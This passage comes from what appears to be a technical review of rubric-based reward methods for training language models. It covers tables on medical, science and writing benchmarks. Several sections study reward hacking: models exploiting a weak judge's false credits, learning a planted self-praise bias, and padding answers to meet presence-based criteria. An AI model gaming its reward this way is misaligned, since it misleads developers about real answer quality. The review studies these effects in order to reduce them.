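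In a closer test, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new criteria in the style of DR Tulu. Their 8B model scored 42.25 on HealthBench with these criteria and 38.89 with a fixed rubric. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the scores were 52.92 and 52.95. So the approach can help when a strong model writes the criteria, but it improved results on only one of the two benchmarks.

They also removed parts of EvoRubric one at a time. The scores are averages over three training runs or, for the model before reinforcement learning, over three rounds of sampled answers:

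| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| No memory of earlier criteria | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| No direct training in writing criteria | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| No reward for agreement between lists | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| No validity check | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 34.19 | 49.25 |

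Without the reward for separating answers, the HealthBench score fell to the level reached with a fixed rubric, which is good evidence that saturation matters. The validity check mattered more on LLMEval-Med, where removing it left the model worse than before training.

Removing that check barely changed HealthBench scores, even though the criteria were often wrong without it. Three experienced annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts and found 39.1% invalid without the check, compared with 5.1% with it. Many of the invalid criteria contained factual errors. A developer who tested only on HealthBench might have concluded that the check was optional.

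Even with the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% after the fourth. Each revision can add a bad criterion, which can stay in the rubric for a long time if it distinguishes between the answers.

People's preferences were also less clear than the benchmark scores. The annotators compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical questions with those of the model trained on GPT-4.1's criteria. They preferred EvoRubric overall on 48% and the other model on 38%. EvoRubric won easily on conciseness and relevance, but it lost on completeness (36% against 46%) and was about level on factual correctness (42% against 44%). Its 2.9-point gain on HealthBench therefore doesn't seem to reflect more accurate answers.

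### Criteria about flaws

RARE includes a comparison that bears directly on the choice between rubrics and error counts. Tian and colleagues ran it with three kinds of replacement criteria. One kind gives full credit when a desired quality is present. Another gives full credit when a flaw seen in the current outputs is absent, and less credit the more serious the flaw is. A mixed version uses both. These are averages over four training runs:

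| Replacement criteria | Script quality | Groups in which scores differed again | Criteria saturated again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired qualities | 73.96 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed | 74.63 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Flaws | 75.80 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Criteria about flaws produced the best scripts. They separated tied outputs more often and stayed useful for longer during training. This fits the argument for error counting, because the writer can fix a flaw in any way. A criterion that describes a good quality may favor a particular kind of script.

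The result doesn't show that error counts beat rubrics, because the judge was still scoring a rubric and most of its criteria hadn't changed. The flaws also came from the current outputs, so a criterion that names one is very likely to give those outputs different scores. But scriptwriting is very different from virtual try-on, and it is encouraging for error counting that a related idea worked there.

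GPT-5.4 wrote the starting rubrics and the replacements and also scored the final scripts, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. However, Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred scripts from the model trained with criteria about flaws to those from the model trained with fixed rubrics. Five computer science PhD students made 60 comparisons, and the majority preferred the scripts from flaw criteria in 38 and those from fixed rubrics in 13. These raters may not judge scripts as a screenwriter would.

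The gains were smaller elsewhere. On WritingBench, which scores writing from 1 to 10, the model reached 8.34 with revision and 8.26 without it.

### Why the final rubric isn't enough

Revising a rubric during training is expensive, and it would be much simpler to revise it once and reuse the result. Fan and Yoon tested this by retraining their 4-billion-parameter models from the beginning with the rubrics that MetaRubric had ended up with:

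| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-ray questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric, no further revision | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on the dental questions. It did worse than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric.

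Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each version of the rubric suits the errors the model is making at the time. This makes sense because, by the end, MetaRubric has shifted weight away from whatever the model has mastered. A new model hasn't mastered those things, but the final rubric rewards it less for learning them.

Tian and colleagues ran almost the opposite test. They continued training a partly trained model with either the original shared rubric or a revised one. Training with the revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types of video. So a revised rubric can help a model that has reached the right stage, even if it is a poor choice at the start of training.

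The evidence from MetaRubric is weak, though. Each configuration was trained only once, and a difference of 0.21 points on HealthBench-Hard could easily be chance. Freezing both the weights and the wording, while keeping the method's other additions, lowered the scores by 3.17 and 4.40 points, to below those of ordinary GRPO. If these differences are real, they suggest that revision accounts for most of the gain.

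A change to the training formula did nearly as much as revising the rubric. Fan and Yoon also trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly above MetaRubric, and 25.72 on the dental questions, slightly below. Skipping that division stops the update from magnifying small, noisy differences between similar outputs. Dr. GRPO also changes how training averages over the length of a response, so the improvement may come from that instead. Either way, trying Dr. GRPO takes far less work than rewriting a rubric throughout training.

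## What models exploit in rubrics and error scores

A model can raise its reward without producing better outputs, which researchers call reward hacking. This doesn't require intent. If a judge gives credit for a disclaimer at the end of an answer, responses with disclaimers get positive advantages and become more common, whether or not the disclaimers help the reader.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

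### Credit that stronger judges reject

To study the first cause, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a weighted-sum rubric reward, using 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses on the same criteria, but its grades were not used in training.

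Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for most of their rubric experiments. On responses from the untrained model, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%. A model can learn to exploit such one-sided errors during training.

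Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that had just gained credit and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge gives credit now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. These were the rates on 300 test prompts per domain:

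| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rule that all three must reject a criterion makes these estimates conservative. But the share of wrong credits under the weak judge could have risen without wrong credits becoming more frequent. Suppose 100 equally weighted criteria gain credit in an early period, 39 of them wrongly. If the model later has less left to learn and only 21 criteria gain credit correctly, the same 39 wrong ones make up 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more of the same mistakes, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

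Training with the weak judge eventually hurt the medical model's HealthBench score, which rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although the weak judge's reward kept rising. (The published figure for this loss is 25% of the model's gain, but the step-by-step scores give about 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Larger models also exploited the weak judge. When 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with it, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

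The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and the weak judge was only 4 to 6 points behind. An expert might have accepted some of the credits that the panel rejected.

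### Three kinds of judging mistake

GPT-5.4 explained each of the 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into categories. The table shows the three main kinds, with invented examples about a stone in the ureter:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Recommends non-contrast CT and explains why it needs no dye | Recommends the scan but gives no explanation |
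| The judge infers something unstated | 34.6% | States that ultrasound can miss small stones | Says that CT is better than ultrasound |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive test | Discusses CT and other scans in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that some weak points are inherent to checking rubrics, not specific to any one model. This is plausible, though GPT-5.4 was prompted to explain why the training judge was wrong and had no option to side with that judge.

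An obvious remedy for the first kind is to split a criterion with two requirements into two. This would remove some judging mistakes but could make compensation worse, because a response that named the scan without explaining it would then earn half the credit under the rubric itself.

Developers who can't afford a panel could use what Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. The model first writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. Those responses score well, since rubrics often state the facts they ask for. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token when the same model scores these responses without and with the rubric:

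$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right]$$

The gap is usually negative, and it moves toward zero as the model becomes more likely to write such responses without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was a poor guide to when to stop training.

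### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response normally. A second judge checked for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present.

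Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs, which tested four biases on each of two datasets. On HealthBench, normal rubric training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Only the planted bonus differed between these two runs, so the comparison is good evidence that a flaw in a judge can cause this damage. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the milder biases of ordinary judges do.

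The exploit emerged anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to emerge sooner when, early in training, responses with the feature were also more likely to succeed at the task. In the instruction-following runs, the bias toward certain words took hold at step 116 and the bias toward self-praise at step 478. A short test run might therefore miss a bias that appears later.

### Criteria that reward saying more

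A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. To study this second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. When the frontier panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings they gave without rubrics, from 1 to 7:

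| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason lies in what the rubrics asked for. A presence-based criterion is one that a response meets by including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion is one that it meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria into these types:

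| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics to include | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
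| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The incentive was lopsided. When each change is multiplied by its share of the weight, the improvement on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the reward, and the decline on absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2. The easiest gains came from disclaimers, which can be worded the same way in every answer.

Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The longer answers contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more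 claims. Unlike an error rate, an error count would penalize them for this.

This evidence is correlational. Each configuration had only one training run, and nobody changed the balance of presence-based and absence-based criteria to see whether the decline in quality disappeared. The pattern was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and absence-based ones have 22.5% of the weight. The judges' overall rating on it fell from 4.64 to 4.41. This milder pattern fits the explanation, but responses to those prompts also lengthened much less.

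The "rubric-free" judges were not neutral either. They had instructions to count false claims and set the factual rating by the number of errors, from 7 for none to 1 for five or more. They also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. So the comparison was closer to one between a rubric and an error count than "rubric-free" implies, and some of the preference for the shorter answers came from the instructions.

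*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a similar comparison with two other judges, which also saw no rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model to one trained on a weighted-sum rubric reward:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, which supports the main finding. In science, they disagreed almost completely, so when judges compare responses without a rubric, the result can depend more on which judge is used than on the responses.

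The paper also disputes the explanation that rubrics do damage because they leave out too many penalties. Training on one overall score did less damage than training on a weighted sum of the same criteria, and missing penalties can't explain that difference. But even the model trained on the overall score did much worse than it had before training, and missing penalties could explain some of that decline.

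### What an error score leaves open

An error score has similar weaknesses. A model can raise its reward by fixing its mistakes or by making them harder to notice. If a judge overlooks a flaw, training favors images with that flaw over images with flaws the judge can see.

In virtual try-on, a model can exploit each type of reward in a different way. Blurred fabric could satisfy a rubric criterion for a striped pattern, and the blur would hide mistakes in the stripes. Under direct scoring, more vivid colors might improve the judge's overall impression even if they no longer match the garment. Under implicit error counting (IEC), an altered background might lower the reward only slightly, because the reward averages five scores and source integrity is just one of them.

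IEC's formula lets high scores on some aspects offset a catastrophic error in another. Ikezogwo and colleagues tell the judge to push an aspect's score toward zero for such an error, such as changing the person's identity or leaving out a major part of the garment. But an image that shows the wrong person and is otherwise perfect would score 0 on source integrity and 1 on the other four aspects, for a reward of 0.80. An image of the right person with small faults in every aspect might score 0.78 on all five, for a lower reward of 0.78. A medical answer that misses the key decision can recover the points elsewhere in the same way.

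The average scores show no sign that this became common. With flat garment pictures, GPT-5's rating for source integrity rose from 0.914 before reinforcement learning to 0.933 after training with IEC. But a few ruined images may barely change an average, and GPT-5 may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5-mini, which provided the training reward.

It is also unclear whether the rubric-trained model was exploiting its rubrics. A model that exploits a rubric should score well on it, but with flat pictures the IEC-trained model also had the highest rubric score, at 0.875. Rubric training may not have taught the model much. Ikezogwo and colleagues show examples where IEC avoids faults that appear under the other rewards, but a few chosen images can't show whether those faults come from exploitation or are ordinary mistakes. The evidence for exploitation would be stronger if a particular flaw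 became more common as the reward rose, while people rated the images lower.

### Why saying little can score well

The easiest way to avoid mistakes is to attempt less, so error counts have a weakness that presence-based rubrics don't. For example, the answer "See a doctor" contains no false medical claims, so a judge that counts only the errors it can find in the text would give it a perfect score. The same judge would mark down a detailed, useful answer that gets one dose wrong.

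A simple model shows why the two rewards push in opposite directions. Suppose a response adds a statement that has probability *p* of being wrong. It earns *b* if it is right and loses *w* if it is wrong. The expected change in reward is:

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,w$$

Suppose a statement earns *b* if it is right, loses *w* if it is wrong, and has probability *p* of being wrong. A pure error count has *b* = 0, so adding any statement that might be wrong lowers the expected reward. A rubric with no penalties has *w* = 0, so adding any statement that might earn credit raises it. When the reward includes both credit and penalties, adding a statement raises the expected reward only if *p* is less than *b*/(*b* + *w*). If a useful fact earns 1 and a false one loses 5, for example, the model gains only by adding statements that have less than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Setting the size of the penalty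 relative to the credit means deciding how much harm a false statement does compared with the benefit of a true one.

Counting omissions as errors solves the problem when the input determines what the output must contain. A judge can see from the garment picture that a sleeve is missing, and a translation evaluator can see that a sentence from the original is missing. This is probably why error counting doesn't push try-on models toward blank images. For medical answers, counting omissions would require a list of the necessary facts, which would essentially be a presence-based rubric.

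A measure that mostly checks for bad decisions can also favor an answer that does little. In the medical results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained Qwen3-4B did far better on the physicians' criteria than the models trained on rubrics. It did so by giving cautious answers that failed most of the detailed requirements in HealthBench.

This problem limits error counting in creative writing more than in most tasks. A prompt for a ghost story doesn't specify a twist, a memorable character or a length. A bland page about someone hearing a noise and going back to bed could contain no contradictions or grammatical errors, while an ambitious story has many more opportunities for errors. Training on an error count would probably favor the bland page, since dullness is hard to list as an error.

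The opposite pressure, toward adding material, seems to do less harm in writing than in medicine. Both rubric-free judges in the earlier table preferred the rubric-trained writing model in nearly every comparison. The writing model's appropriateness score rose by 16.0 points, while the medical model's fell by 28.9.

### Adding penalties to a rubric

Rubrics as Rewards (RaR; Gunjal et al.) found no benefit from pitfall criteria, which cover mistakes and so might correct a rubric that rewards too much and penalizes too little. The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without them.

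The result is less discouraging than it looks, because the judge gave one overall rating and could mark down a mistake even when no criterion mentioned it. HealthBench is also a poor test of whether the model learned to avoid mistakes, since most of its weight goes to what an answer includes. A pitfall written before training is a guess about what the model will get wrong. In RARE, where criteria about flaws did help, the rubric writer could see the flaws in the current outputs.

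Under GRPO, it makes no difference whether a rubric adds 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall or subtracts 0.8 for falling into it, unless the reward has a floor at zero that removes part of the deduction. Either way, the difference between a response that avoids the pitfall and one that doesn't is 0.8, and GRPO calculates advantages only from differences within the group. The size of the penalty does matter, as does whether a response can make up for it on other criteria.

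In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use a veto to prevent this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, with rubrics that include common misreadings as pitfalls. If the judge confirms that a response contains one of these misreadings, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria, so listing true facts can't make up for the mistake.

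Rubrics raised the model's average on four general and academic tests from 66.25 to 67.74 with one combined reward, and to 68.04 with credit assigned to particular parts of the response. But Tian and colleagues give no result for the same rubrics without the veto, so the veto's contribution is unknown. The judge reads the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can catch only misreadings that the rubric writer predicted.

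A veto also makes false alarms more harmful. If a rubric has three pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, about 14% of flawless responses lose all their credit, whereas a deduction would only lower their scores.

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics on a much larger scale. It turns ordinary documents into questions, reference answers and rubrics that combine positive criteria with negative ones for common failures. Of the 1,108,163 criteria, 291,116 are negative, about three per question.

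A criterion with a negative weight can still penalize a response for leaving something out, though. In one ARES medical example, a response loses 10 points if it fails to explain the difference between two amino acids, arginine and lysine. It can avoid that penalty only by saying more, so the 26% share of negative criteria may overstate how much these rubrics discourage padding and false claims.

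Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four rewards:

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | Following exact constraints (IFEval) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One generic rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Comparison with the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| ARES rubrics | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

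ARES rubrics had the best average, mostly because of IFEval. On HealthBench they scored lowest of the four rewards, nearly nine points below comparison with the reference answer. Together with the RaR and V-Rubrics results, this leaves little direct evidence that penalties written in advance improve a model. It doesn't show that the negative criteria did harm, because the rewards differ in several other ways.

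### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach leaves the rubric as it is and makes it a less predictable target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random share of the criteria at each training step. The reward becomes:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *s* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *m* is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The same criteria count for every response in a group, since otherwise one response could score higher than another just because easier criteria were drawn for it. At least three criteria always count.

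Leaving out some of a rubric's criteria each time a response is scored is meant to weaken shortcuts. Many rubrics include a criterion such as "is well organized", which a model can satisfy by starting every answer with bullet points. If that criterion counts only half the time, the shortcut earns a reward less reliably. A response that is better in many ways still scores well whichever criteria remain.

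Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for testing. These are their results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Training and test | Share dropped | Best score during training | Late score | Criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
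| Medicine, HealthBench-Hard | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, ResearchQA | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but it didn't stop the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, compared with 57.4 from continuing with dropout. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is, although the self-internalization gap might help locate it.

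The benefit was less consistent for smaller models. For the 1.7B model, dropping about half the criteria made no difference to the medical score late in training. For the 8B medical model, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Each setting had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward good organization and each independently has a 50% chance of being absent, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout treats criteria with similar wording as one unit, so all three are absent 50% of the time. This further improved the scores given by the stronger judge in both domains and at every model size.

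The stronger judge still used rubrics, so these gains mainly show that the model exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes less, not that its answers were shorter or more accurate. If most criteria reward adding something, most of those left after dropout will too.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics (ProRubric), which deal with compensation more directly. Before training, a language model sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, for example, the stages are ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria.

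Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something seriously wrong, such as delaying urgent care. The clause affects only its own group, unlike the veto in V-Rubrics.

The researchers also scored their edited answers with the ProRubric reward. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it still raised the ProRubric reward, but by 2.2 points instead of 7.3.

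These are the medical results after training Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
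| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. Asking the judge for one overall score is much simpler and did just as well in medicine, but in science ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, more than twice as many as the overall score did.

The failure clauses clearly changed the reward for a needless test, but this experiment doesn't establish that they improved the trained model. They added 2.3 points to its appropriateness score, which is within the variation between runs.

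Limiting response length hardly helped, even though long answers are the most visible symptom. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both. But its medical answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because the rewards for the separate groups are still added together and extra material can still increase the total.

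Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses released with the rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3 instead of lowering it, and scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5% with fine-tuning, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1%.
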